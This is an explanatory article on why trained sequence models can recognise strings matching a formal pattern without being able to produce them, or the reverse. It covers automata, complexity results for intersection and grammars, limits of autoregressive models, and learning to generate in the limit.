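# Recognising a pattern and producing a string that matches it: why learned models can do one without the other, and how to test both

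## Two uses of one pattern: checking a string and writing one

A pattern is a finite description that any string of symbols either satisfies or does not. Examples include the regular expression a website uses to check an email address, the grammar of a programming language, and the rules for a new password. Someone can use a pattern to decide whether an existing string fits it, which is recognition, or to write a new string that fits it, which is production. Most papers use "generation" for production, and many use "verification" or "validation" for recognition when the string is a proposed answer to a question.

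Checking and writing both depend on the same set of strings, those that match the pattern. A programmer who has the pattern written down can use it to build a program for either task. But a trained sequence model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, may judge strings correctly and still write ones that break the pattern, or the reverse. Researchers disagree about which skill is easier for these models, how to compare the two fairly, and whether training on one improves the other.

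### Strings, patterns and members

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, and the empty string, which has no symbols, also counts. A language is any set of strings, finite or infinite, whether or not the strings mean anything. A recogniser is any device that takes a string and either accepts or rejects it. A pattern's language is the set of all strings that satisfy the pattern, and these strings are called its members.

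A regular expression describes a language using smaller patterns that can be joined end to end, offered as alternatives or repeated. An asterisk marks repetition. The expression `a*b*`, an example in *Language Generation* (2025), matches any number of a's followed by any number of b's, so it matches aab and bbb but not aba.

A finite automaton is a small machine that describes the same kind of language as a regular expression. It has a fixed number of states, one of which is the start, and it reads the string from left to right. The current state and the next symbol determine which state it moves to. If it is in an accepting state after the last symbol, it accepts the string. Every regular expression has an equivalent automaton and vice versa, though converting an automaton into an expression can make the description exponentially longer. Neither can describe the set of strings in which a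 run of a's is followed by exactly as many b's, because an automaton would need a new state for every possible count. A pattern like that needs a grammar, a list of rules for rewriting symbols into longer sequences.

### The divisible-by-3 pattern

One small pattern can show both uses. Strings are made of the letters a, b and c, which are worth 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A string matches the pattern when the values of its letters add up to a multiple of 3. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) use this example to illustrate their tests of language models in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*.

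The automaton has three states, 0, 1 and 2, one for each remainder the running sum can leave when divided by 3. State 0 is both the start state and the only accepting state. Reading an a leaves the automaton in the same state. Reading a b moves it one state forward, from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, or 2 back to 0. Reading a c moves it two states forward, which is equivalent to one state back.

On the string abcab, the automaton starts in state 0, stays there on a, moves to 1 on b, returns to 0 on c, stays there on a, and ends in 1 on the final b. State 1 is not accepting, so the automaton rejects the string. Adding the letters' values gives the same result, since 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.

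The same three states can be used to write a member, for example one of five symbols. The writer may choose any first four symbols, say b, b, c and a, and follow the state, which runs 1, 2, 1, 1. The last symbol must then bring the remainder back to 0. From state 1 only c does this, giving bbcac, with a sum of 6. From state 2 the symbol needed is b, and from state 0 it is a. Exactly one of the three symbols works after any beginning, so a third of all five-symbol strings are members. This fraction is the pattern's density at that length. Changing the last symbol also repairs the rejected string abcab, since replacing its final b with a gives the member abcaa. A non-member only an edit or so away from a member is called a hard negative, and in this pattern every non-member is one.

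### How a language model writes a string

An autoregressive model writes from left to right, one token at a time. A token is the model's unit of text and may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the loop. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities from the longer text. A special end token stops the process. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) counts the decision to stop among them:

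p(abc) = p(a) × p(b after a) × p(c after ab) × p(end after abc)

Butoi and colleagues define the valid next symbols after a prefix as those that continue it in at least one string matching the pattern. In the divisible-by-3 pattern, a, b and c are valid at every step because any prefix can be extended to a matching string, while the end token is valid only in state 0. A model that is free to choose the length can therefore go wrong only by stopping in state 1 or 2. By contrast, once a model has written ba under the pattern `a*b*`, no continuation can make the string match.

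### How the same model can judge a string

The simplest way to get a judgement from a model is to ask for one. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the model a grammar and a string and let it reason however it liked, as long as it ended with "Yes" if the grammar generates the string and "No" if it does not. An experimenter can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two answer words. Either way, judging is itself a small act of production and requires more than a grasp of the pattern. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have the same command of sentence structure as any other model and still fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

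Another method skips the question and uses the probability the model gives to the string itself. An ideal writer would give non-members a probability of zero. Hu and colleagues note that language models give every string a little more than zero, and the amount depends on much besides membership. For example, an invented model gives a, b, c and the end token a probability of 0.25 each in state 0. In the other two states, it gives each symbol 0.33 and wrongly leaves 0.01 for the end token. The non-member b then has a probability of 0.25 × 0.01, or 1 in 400, while the member abcabc has a probability of about 1 in 9,400, mostly because it is longer. In this example, comparing two strings of equal length that differ in one symbol ranks them correctly, with abcabc 25 times as probable as abcabb.

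Hu and colleagues tested 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and found that probability also separated good natural sentences from bad ones poorly when they ignored the pairing. They defend comparisons within a minimal pair, which is two sentences with nearly the same message, one of which contains a single error. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test for formal languages, which measures how reliably a model gives strings in the language a higher probability than strings that are one edit away from belonging to it.

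Researchers can also add an output to the model and train it to judge strings. A neural network turns the string it reads into lists of numbers. Butoi and colleagues add a small layer, the recognition head, that converts the last of these lists into a probability that the string matches the pattern. They count a probability of one half or more as acceptance. Because the head learns from labelled strings, it can rely on information that the model does not use when it writes.

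These methods can give different results for the same model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared prompts with string probabilities on pairs of English sentences, using 21 open models of 2024 with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Both methods were accurate, but the agreement between them was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models below 70 billion parameters scored higher when tested by probability, and larger ones when tested by prompt. A finding that a model "cannot recognise" a pattern is therefore incomplete without the method used.

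### Why the tasks differ

A recogniser gives a yes-or-no answer about a string that someone else chose. Whoever picks the strings sets the difficulty, and the recogniser has to handle long strings, odd strings and near misses such as abcab. A model producing a string makes its own choices and needs only one success, so it may keep to short strings or easy symbols. For example, a model that writes aaa every time never breaks the divisible-by-3 pattern. Peyrichou (2026) argues in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* that the real difference is that the given string always constrains recognition, while production may or may not be constrained.

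Computing time does not explain the difference in a case this simple. Peyrichou notes that for regular languages, the kind that finite automata describe, both tasks take time proportional to the length of the string. For richer grammars, recognition becomes slower while free production stays fast, but extra requirements on the output, such as a particular meaning, can make production very hard too. Even in the small pattern, requiring the five-symbol member to begin with bbca leaves only one possible answer.

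A wrong verdict affects only one string, but when a model writes a string, a wrong symbol becomes part of the text from which it computes every later symbol. Training also differs, since a label supplies only one bit per string, as Butoi and colleagues point out, whereas training on next symbols supplies a target at every position.

### Four possible outcomes

A model can have both skills, either one alone, or neither. For the divisible-by-3 pattern the four cases might look like this:

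| | Writes members | Writes many non-members |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges strings well** | Tracks the remainder and uses it in both tasks | Tracks the remainder while reading, but stops writing without regard to it |
| **Judges strings badly** | Writes only a's, and cannot tell abcab from abcaa | Has picked up little beyond the alphabet |

Models with only one of the two skills are easy to construct. Butoi and colleagues train some of their networks on labels alone, which gives them a recognition head but no output trained to write strings. The model that writes only a's can write but not recognise. Every string it writes belongs to the language, but its support (the strings it gives a probability above zero) is only a small part of the language, so we can't tell from its perfect record whether it has learned anything about b or c. Real models have each skill to some degree, so placing one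 in the table requires scores that account for lucky guesses.

### Three ways of having a pattern

A model can get a pattern from a description or examples in the prompt, or from training, which builds the pattern into the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

When the prompt states the pattern, as in the test by Petty and colleagues, the model has all the information it needs and must apply it. The statement can take many forms. The divisible-by-3 pattern fits into one sentence about sums, but a prompt could also give the automaton's moves or an equivalent regular expression (the upright bar separates alternatives):

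`(a|ca*b|(b|ca*c)(a|ba*c)*(c|ba*b))*`

All three define the same members, and there is no reason to expect a model to find them equally usable.

When the prompt holds only examples, the model first has to work out what they have in common. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning, since the examples change the model's behaviour but not its weights. Peyrichou treats inferring a grammar from strings as a separate problem, harder in kind than recognising or producing strings with a known grammar. Examples can also mislead by fitting more than one pattern. The strings aaa, abc, bbb and ccc all belong to the divisible-by-3 language, but they also fit the pattern "any three symbols". A model that continues with aab breaks the intended pattern but follows the other one. Gupta and colleagues add that the divisible-by-3 language is especially hard to identify from its members, because no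 sequence of symbols brings the automaton to a known state whatever state it starts in.

When a model learns the pattern in training, the examples change its weights, so the prompt doesn't need to restate the pattern. Butoi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, with 10,000 labelled strings for each language. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models, continuing their training on new material.

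Results for one of these routes need not hold for another. Ghosh and colleagues taught the same formal languages to 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, both by fine-tuning and with examples in the prompt. On their one-edit test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every model scored above 0.99 after enough fine-tuning. With at most 32 examples in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Most models also did better with fine-tuning when the number of examples was equal, but not on languages whose grammar the researchers had altered. Outside formal languages, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) reports cases in which models generalise more flexibly from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same data.

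Stating a pattern and showing examples of it are not interchangeable either. According to *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), instructions and examples for the same task activate only partly overlapping mechanisms inside a model. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, found that language models underuse very specific descriptions when they answer without reasoning, but that most use them almost optimally with reasoning switched on. Their task was predicting numbers, so applying the result to strings is a conjecture, but it is relevant because an exact pattern is as specific as a description can be.

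### Three views of the two skills

Some argue that checking a string is easier than producing one, because a checker only has to assess a string that a writer would have to find. Others argue that producing can be easier, because a writer can keep to strings it handles well, while a checker has to deal with any string it is given. A third view is that recognition and production are a single ability, and that the apparent gap comes from differences in how researchers measure the two.

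## The view that checking is easier than producing

Many problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the solution takes only a minute or two. Researchers often say the same of language models. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, write that models may recognise correct reasoning even when they struggle to generate correct answers reliably. Some support for this view comes from training, where a model may be able to verify a fact before it can produce it. The strongest support comes from the theory of computation, beginning with patterns that combine several conditions.

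### Finding a string that meets several conditions

Suppose a string must match several patterns, each given as a finite automaton. A program can check a string by running each automaton over it once, so ten patterns take ten passes. To produce a string, the program must find one that every automaton accepts, and there may be none.

A small case uses strings made only of a's. The length must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 4 when divided by 5, and 6 when divided by 7. Each condition needs only a small automaton that counts in a cycle, and the four have 2, 3, 5 and 7 states. A run of 209 a's is easy to check:

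209 = 2 × 104 + 1  
209 = 3 × 69 + 2  
209 = 5 × 41 + 4  
209 = 7 × 29 + 6

*Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (Wehar, 2025) describes the standard way to find such a string, which is to build one automaton that tracks all the others. Each of its states is a list of their states. Here it starts at (0, 0, 0, 0), moves to (1, 1, 1, 1) after one a, and to (0, 2, 2, 2) after two. There are 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 such lists, and only (1, 2, 4, 6) is accepting. A search that starts from the empty string reaches it last, after 209 a's. With the first ten primes instead of the first four, the separate automata have 129 states in total and the combined one has about 6.5 billion.

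This example has a shortcut. Each remainder is one less than its divisor, so the length plus one must be a multiple of 210. Number theory offers a similar shortcut whenever each condition allows exactly one remainder and the divisors are different primes. But when a condition may allow several remainders, *Finite Automata Intersection Non-Emptiness* (Fernau, Hoffmann and Wehar, 2021) shows that, for strings of a single letter, deciding whether any string meets every condition is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe no such method exists.

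The proof translates logical formulas into automata. One such translation assigns each true-or-false variable its own prime number. The variable is true if dividing the string's length by that prime leaves a remainder of 1, and false if it leaves 0. With primes 2 and 3, the condition "A1 or not A2" becomes an automaton that rejects every length that leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2 and 1 when divided by 3, such as 4 or 10. A length that all the automata accept gives values that make the whole formula true. Deciding whether such values exist is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

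The search becomes even harder with a larger alphabet. Wehar recounts that Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether several automata accept a common string is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof uses strings that record the run of a computer program step by step. One automaton checks that each step follows the program's rules. Each of the others checks that what the program reads from one part of the memory is what it last wrote there. A string that all of them accept records a complete and successful run, so deciding whether such a string exists also decides whether the program can succeed. According to *On the Complexity of Intersection Non-emptiness for Star-Free Language Classes* (2021), the problem stays PSPACE-complete even with two letters and simple patterns that depend only on which short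 sequences a string contains.

Part of this difficulty comes from the length of the answer, since the shortest common member may have billions of symbols. Checking it is then slow too, so it is fairer to compare the tasks on strings of modest length. Fernau and colleagues note that the problem drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete if the task sets a length and the input is treated as at least that long. Checking is then quick, but every known method of finding a member takes exponential time on some inputs.

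Most statements of this kind depend on unproved assumptions about what fast programs can do. Wehar proved a weaker one without such assumptions. If n is the total size of the automata, no method that runs in time proportional to n raised to a power below 2 can decide whether they all accept a common string.

Checking can take a lot of computation, however. Many programming languages extend regular expressions with backreferences, which require a later part of the string to repeat an earlier part. The expression `([01]*)\1` matches any string of 0s and 1s written twice, such as 011011, so producing a match only requires choosing a string and copying it. *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (Kumabe and Uezato, 2026) explains that backreferences make matching NP-complete when the expression is part of the input, because the checker may have to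 search for how to cut the string into pieces. If the expression can store at most k pieces, the best general method takes time proportional to the string's length to the power 2k + 1, which is polynomial but reaches the seventh power with three pieces.

### Writing from left to right

A checker has the whole string available before it gives an answer. An autoregressive model has to output each symbol before the later ones exist, so it needs a way to identify which beginnings can still be extended to a matching string. This is easy for a single finite automaton, because a program can compute in advance which states can lead to an accepting state. For other patterns, identifying these beginnings can be as hard as finding a whole matching string.

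*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on the knapsack problem. The pattern is a list of whole-number weights and a target. A string has one 0 or 1 for each weight, and it matches if the weights marked 1 add up to the target. With weights 3, 5, 8 and 11 and a target of 16, both 0101 and 1110 match. Checking a string takes one sum, but finding one that matches is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

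Botta and colleagues also show how much a model gains from a helper that checks whether a partial string can still become a match. Suppose a model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and the only matching string is twenty 0s. If the model writes complete strings and a checker rejects the wrong ones, the model needs about 21 million symbol draws on average to succeed. If the helper rejects each wrong symbol immediately, it needs about 40. Constrained decoding uses this method for patterns where the helper takes little computation. For the knapsack pattern, a perfect helper would itself have to solve the NP-hard problem.

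Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, turned this difficulty into a general limit. They begin with a function that gives every string a weight, which is positive for strings in the support and zero for all others. If all the weights have a finite total, dividing by that total turns them into probabilities. For any beginning u, let Z(u) be the total weight of all strings that start with u. The probability that the next symbol is s is then:

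p(s after u) = Z(us) / Z(u)

Computing the weight of one complete string can be quick even when computing Z(u), the sum of the weights of all continuations, is slow.

A model is compact, in their sense, if its number of parameters grows at most polynomially with the length of the string. Their standard autoregressive model is compact and also computes each next-symbol probability in polynomial time. It may have different parameters for each length, and training may use any amount of data and computing power to find them, so the limit applies regardless of the training method.

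Each string in the example is a logical formula, encoded in 0s and 1s, followed by values that make it true. One such string is the formula "(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)" followed by 1101, which makes A1, A2 and A4 true and A3 false. A program can check a string by putting the values into the formula and testing whether the result is true. Every valid string of length n has weight (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹, and all other strings have weight zero.

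Now suppose that a model has written a formula and must choose the first value. It should give 1 a positive probability only if some solution makes A1 true. Lin and colleagues use this choice to find out whether an arbitrary formula F has any solution at all. They build a second formula, F′, in which they rename A1 as A2, A2 as A3 and so on, and add a new A1:

F′ = (every variable is false) or (A1 is true and the renamed F is true)

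Setting every variable to false always satisfies F′, so at least one member begins with F′ and the next-symbol probabilities are defined. A solution to F′ that begins with 1 has to satisfy the renamed F, so the probability of 1 after F′ is above zero exactly when F has a solution.

For example, if F is "A1", the solutions of F′ are 00 and 11. These have equal weight because they are the same length, so the probability of 1 is one half. If F is "A1 and not A1", which can never be true, the only solution of F′ is 00, so the probability of 1 is zero.

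A standard autoregressive model with this distribution would therefore solve the satisfiability problem in polynomial time. The argument depends only on whether a probability is above zero, so it applies to every model with the same support, however the model divides probability among the members. Lin and colleagues conclude that, for some patterns that a program can check in polynomial time, every compact autoregressive model gives positive probability to some non-member or zero probability to some member.

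The conclusion depends on the assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it receives a helpful text of polynomial length for each input length. A trained model's parameters serve as that text. The assumption is stronger than the conjecture that NP differs from P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without such a text. Maier (2026) reports in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that nobody had proved even that conjecture as of late November 2026. The same month, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a long-standing "warmup" for proving P ≠ NP.

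Real language models give every string at least a little probability, so a theorem about exact support may not apply to them. Lin and colleagues therefore also considered approximations. Suppose F′ has ten extra variables that may take any value when A1 is true. Each solution of F then produces 1,024 solutions of F′ that begin with 1, while only one solution of F′ begins with 0. The probability of 0 after F′ is exactly 1 if F has no solution and at most 1 in 1,025 if it has one, so even a rough estimate of that probability would show whether F has a solution. Lin and colleagues extended this result to a distribution in which every string has positive probability.

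A more familiar example is the set of strings that contain a whole number followed by its prime factors, such as 3599 followed by 59 and 61. A program can choose the primes, multiply them, and print the product in front. A left-to-right model has to write the product first and then find its factors. According to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), if factoring is hard for typical large numbers, the output of any ordinary autoregressive model will differ almost completely from that of the program once the strings are long enough. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, prove that the order of writing causes this difficulty. A model that can insert symbols anywhere can write the factors and then put their product at the front. The same holds for every one-way function, which is easy to compute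 and hard to undo, when the strings give its result before its input.

These results concern models that must be able to produce every string in a language, or produce strings in the right proportions. A model that can choose easy strings can avoid mistakes by writing 8 followed by its prime factors 2, 2 and 2, or a formula followed by an obvious solution. The task becomes hard again when a user supplies the number or formula and asks the model to continue.

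### Scoring strings with a writer's probabilities

A model that cannot write all and only the right strings also cannot check them by giving positive probability to those strings and zero to all others. The model computes a string's probability by multiplying next-symbol probabilities, including the one that is hard to compute. If it gave positive probability to the right strings and no others, it would have exactly the support that the theorem rules out. Lin and colleagues point out that this limit applies even to problems where a fast verification program exists.

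A separate recogniser does not have this problem. Lin and colleagues describe one for formulas whose clauses each join three terms with "or". It is a recurrent network, which reads a string symbol by symbol and updates its internal units. The network has one unit for every possible clause. When it reads a clause in the formula, it switches that clause's unit on, and when it reads a value, it switches off the units of all clauses that the value satisfies. If any unit is still on at the end, it rejects the string.

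For example, the formula "(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (not A1 or A2 or A4)" switches on two units, one for each clause. With the values 1101, the first value switches off the first unit and the second value switches off the second, so the network accepts. With 1000, the second unit stays on, so the network rejects. The number of units grows only with the cube of the number of variables. A compact network can therefore recognise this set of strings exactly, although no compact autoregressive model has the set as its support.

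Probability can still be useful for some kinds of checking. Lin and colleagues also prove that if one of these models gives every member a positive probability, it must score some non-member at least as high as some member. But their proof relies on the member being longer, so comparing two strings of equal length with the same formula can still work. A model could choose all the values at random, then check them and give the end token a high probability only if they satisfy the formula. It would often write non-members, but it would always give a correct candidate a higher probability than an incorrect one of the same length.

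### Kinds of model that avoid the limit

Lin and colleagues compare four kinds of model. Each either lacks something the others have or is limited in the patterns it can match exactly.

| Kind of model | Compact | Quick to score a string | Quick to write a string | Patterns that can be its support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, but not all, of those a program can check in polynomial time |
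| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No | All of those a program can check in polynomial time, but no NP-complete ones |
| Latent-variable autoregressive | Yes | No | Yes | All patterns in NP |
| Lookup | No | Yes | Yes | Any pattern |

An energy-based model gives each complete string a score, and the scores do not have to add up to 1. It can therefore use any fast checking program as its scoring rule, but it has no direct way to generate a string from left to right. Lin and colleagues combined an energy-based model with an ordinary autoregressive one, using a learned score for the whole string to adjust the autoregressive model's probability. The combined model predicted text slightly better than the ordinary model on all three text collections and with both network designs they tested.

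A latent-variable model writes some symbols that the reader never sees. To write formulas that have a solution, it can choose values for the variables, write random clauses that those values satisfy, and then delete the values. Lin and colleagues restrict the formulas to a standard form, lists of clauses joined by "and". The model writes only formulas that have a solution, and any such formula has some chance of appearing. Nobody knows a fast way to check whether a formula has a solution, so here producing is easier than checking. The hidden symbols have to come first, because adding them after the visible ones gives the model no extra power.

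A lookup model stores its answers in a table in advance. It can match any pattern for strings up to a given length, but the table grows exponentially with that length. For strings of fifty 0s and 1s, a complete table would need about 1.1 quadrillion entries.

### How errors add up

Even for an easy pattern, a model may choose a wrong symbol now and then. Suppose that it writes 50 symbols and has a 2% chance at each step of making an error that it cannot repair. The chance that the string is valid is:

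0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a model has an independent 2% chance of error at each symbol, and any error makes the string invalid, about 36% of its 50-symbol strings will match the pattern, and about 13% of its 100-symbol strings will. For 99% of the 50-symbol strings to match, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.02% per symbol, or one error in 5,000.

Whether an error can be repaired depends on the pattern. In the language that repeats 01, a model that has written 010 must write 1 next. If it writes 0 instead, no continuation can make the string valid. In the divisible-by-3 language, a model that writes c in place of b can still choose an ending that brings the remainder back to 0. If it makes such errors on 2% of symbols but always tracks what it has written, only an error on the last of the 50 symbols makes the string invalid. About 98% of its strings are then valid, compared with 36% for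 the repeated 01.

Balanced brackets fall between these two. A model can close an extra opening bracket later if it has room, but it cannot undo an unmatched closing bracket.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In practice, one error may lead to others, because the model must then continue from a beginning unlike those in its training data. Botta and colleagues found signs of this in their experiments and suggest that unfamiliar beginnings are one cause of a model's mistakes. If so, an error may lead to more errors even when the pattern allows the model to repair it.

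A checker can make errors at each symbol too. If it has a 2% chance of losing track of the remainder at every step, it also has only a 36% chance of reading 50 symbols without an error. But its errors do not change the string, so it can read the same text again. It may also give the right verdict by luck, since there are only two possible verdicts. Accumulated error therefore favours checking only if a model reads more reliably than it writes, or if it can read the string more than once.

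### How far the argument reaches

The hardness results describe worst cases, and many patterns people use are much easier. To find a string that one automaton accepts, a program only needs to find a path from the start state to an accepting state, which takes time proportional to the automaton's size. Finding a string that several automata all accept is also manageable if there are few of them. The combined automaton with 210 states is small enough to search easily, and the search becomes unmanageable only as the number of conditions grows. Lin and colleagues say they do not know whether most patterns with fast checkers are beyond compact autoregressive models, or whether only specially built patterns are.

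In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023), Du, Mei and Eisner call the hard distributions in that proof "artificial", though Eisner co-wrote the proof. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sets of values for random formulas with 15 variables and 64 clauses, a ratio that tends to produce formulas that are hard to solve. Sets of values that violated fewer clauses were more probable. Given the first five values, the models had to predict the other ten.

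An ordinary three-layer model reached 87.5% accuracy, and a five-layer one reached 88.6%. A version that sampled several possible continuations before choosing each value reached 88.9%. When Du and colleagues made those continuations almost random, performance fell only slightly, so the benefit may have come from extra computation rather than looking ahead. The test was also too small to show exponential growth, since 15 variables have only 32,768 possible combinations of values.

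Models that write out intermediate working before they answer are a more serious challenge to the left-to-right argument. The working plays the same role as the hidden symbols in a latent-variable model, because it comes before the answer and only the answer has to fit the pattern. A model asked for any large number followed by its prime factors can choose two primes in its working, multiply them, and begin its answer with the product. It can also test a draft in its working and correct mistakes that it could not fix in the final string.

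The model still has to search when someone else sets the conditions. If a user asks it to factor a large number, it has to find the factors either in its working or in its answer, and the same applies to finding a solution to a formula. Working of polynomial length allows only a polynomial amount of computation, so if P differs from NP, there will be formulas for which a model can quickly check a proposed solution but cannot find one.

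## The view that producing can be easier than checking

People who think producing is easier argue that a writer can choose strings it knows how to build, while a checker has to judge whatever string it is given. With a known grammar, for example, a writer can produce a string in the language just by following the rules. They also cite theorems showing that a learner can produce new strings in a language from examples, even when it can never identify the language.

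### Writing and reading with a known grammar

A context-free grammar consists of rules that replace a placeholder with a sequence of symbols. The following rules use one placeholder, S, and describe the non-empty strings of a's and b's that have even length and read the same in both directions:

S → aSa  
S → bSb  
S → aa  
S → bb

To write a member, a program starts with S and applies rules until no placeholder remains. For example, it may go from S to aSa to abSba to abaaba. Every run that ends produces a member, so the program never has to check its work. A program that receives abaaba has to work backwards to rules that could have produced it. With this grammar, it can compare letters from the two ends. Other grammars put two placeholders side by side, and the program then has to try every point where the string might divide. With the rules S → SS and S → a, the string aaaa has five possible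 structures, and a string of eleven a's has 16,796. The standard method avoids listing them all by recording in a table which placeholders could produce each stretch of the string.

Peyrichou compares the costs for a string of n symbols:

| Kind of grammar | Time to decide whether a string is a member | Time to produce some member |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | n | n |
| Context-free | n³ by the standard method, about n^2.37 by a faster one | n to n² |
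| Mildly context-sensitive | n⁶ | n² to n³ |
| Context-sensitive | PSPACE-complete | n³ |
| Unrestricted | No program can always decide | No limit |

The figure of 2.37 comes from a 2024 result on matrix multiplication, and any faster way to multiply matrices also speeds up context-free recognition.

The context-sensitive row of the table understates the work of production, because it counts only the steps of a derivation that succeeds. A program that picks rules blindly may reach a sequence that no further rules can turn into a finished string. No program can decide, for every context-sensitive grammar, whether the grammar produces any string. Context-free grammars don't have this problem, because a program can in advance find and remove the rules that lead to dead ends.

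### Peyrichou's six dimensions

Peyrichou's paper surveys theory and reports no experiments. It sets out six dimensions along which producing and recognising differ: computational complexity, ambiguity, directionality, information, inference and temporality.

The table above covers computational complexity. Ambiguity means that one string may have many structures, even though a full list of rule choices gives exactly one string. Directionality is the order of work. A writer goes from the starting placeholder down to the finished symbols, whereas a reader can work down from the placeholder, up from the symbols, or both. Information is what a speaker knows and a listener has to guess, such as who has the telescope in "I saw the man with the telescope". Inference is finding an unknown grammar from examples. Peyrichou treats it as the extreme case of recognition, in which the reader knows nothing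 about the grammar.

Temporality concerns uncertainty about the next symbol, measured as surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the reader gave to the symbol that came next. A symbol with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. For a writer who has already decided what to write, every symbol has zero surprisal. A language model that draws its next token at random is uncertain too, but Peyrichou argues that a writer chooses this uncertainty, while a reader has no choice about it.

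Some of these differences matter little when the only question is whether a string belongs to the language. A checker needs to find only one derivation, even if there are many, and it does not need to know what the writer meant. Peyrichou also rejects the idea that producing is always easier. Building a sentence from a given collection of words is NP-complete even for context-free grammars, although recognising their sentences takes polynomial time.

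A language model uses the same weights to write strings and to score them, but Peyrichou argues that the asymmetry between producing and checking remains. Writing is easy only because the model has already analysed a huge amount of text in training. The model's score for a string gives its probability but not its derivation. Requirements on format, accuracy or safety can also make writing hard again. The argument about training gives little support to the view that producing is easier for a trained model, because checking benefits from the same training. The argument about derivations applies only to the score, since a user can also ask a chatbot to write out a sentence's structure.

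### What transformers need for recognition

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. Under a standard conjecture about parallel computation, there are regular languages that no such transformer can recognise at every length. In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) worked out how much extra computation is enough to recognise context-free languages. They let the transformer repeat some of its layers, and they add blank padding symbols to the input as extra working space.

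For a string of N symbols, the method repeats the layers a number of times proportional to log N and uses about N⁶ padding symbols, or about a trillion when N is 100. It needs few repetitions because it cuts the string's structure into pieces of balanced size, which shrink quickly. It needs so much padding because some pieces have a gap in the middle. Such a piece has four endpoints, and cutting it adds two more positions, making six positions with up to N possible values each.

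If every string has at most one structure, about N³ padding symbols are enough, or a million at that length, though the layers must repeat more often. If each rule also has at most one placeholder on its right-hand side, about N² are enough, or 10,000. Jerad and colleagues do not show that recognition requires this much padding. In their experiments, transformers with repeated layers and padding often beat fixed-depth ones, by 4 to 8 percentage points on harder languages such as palindromes and nested brackets of two kinds.

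A transformer may be able to write members of a language that it cannot recognise. Suppose each symbol is an instruction for rearranging five cards, and a string matches if the cards end in their original order. An automaton for this pattern needs 120 states, one for each order of the cards. This language is a standard example of a regular language that fixed-depth transformers cannot recognise if the conjecture holds. But to write a matching string, a model can choose any instruction, follow it with the one that undoes it, and repeat. It only has to look back one symbol, without tracking the cards.

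The limit applies to a model that gives its verdict immediately. If the model can write out the order of the cards after each instruction, every step requires only one rearrangement. The same method works for any regular language, because the model can write down the automaton's state after each symbol.

### Learning to write without identifying the language

When a learner has only examples, producing has a larger theoretical advantage. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an opponent secretly picks one language from a list of candidates, each containing infinitely many strings. The opponent shows the learner members of that language one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every member. The learner can test whether any string belongs to any candidate on the list, but it never sees labelled non-members and gets no feedback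 on its answers. After each example, it writes a string that has not yet appeared. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it writes belongs to the opponent's language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates, such as all regular languages or all context-free languages. In an older version of the game, the learner has to name the language instead. Gold showed in 1967 that no learner can do this in general, even for regular languages, and Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which collections allow it.

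The producer can fail if it always writes strings from the first candidate that contains all the examples. For instance, if the first candidate is "all strings" and the true language is "strings of even length", every example will also belong to the first candidate. The producer will therefore never reject that candidate, and may keep writing strings of odd length forever.

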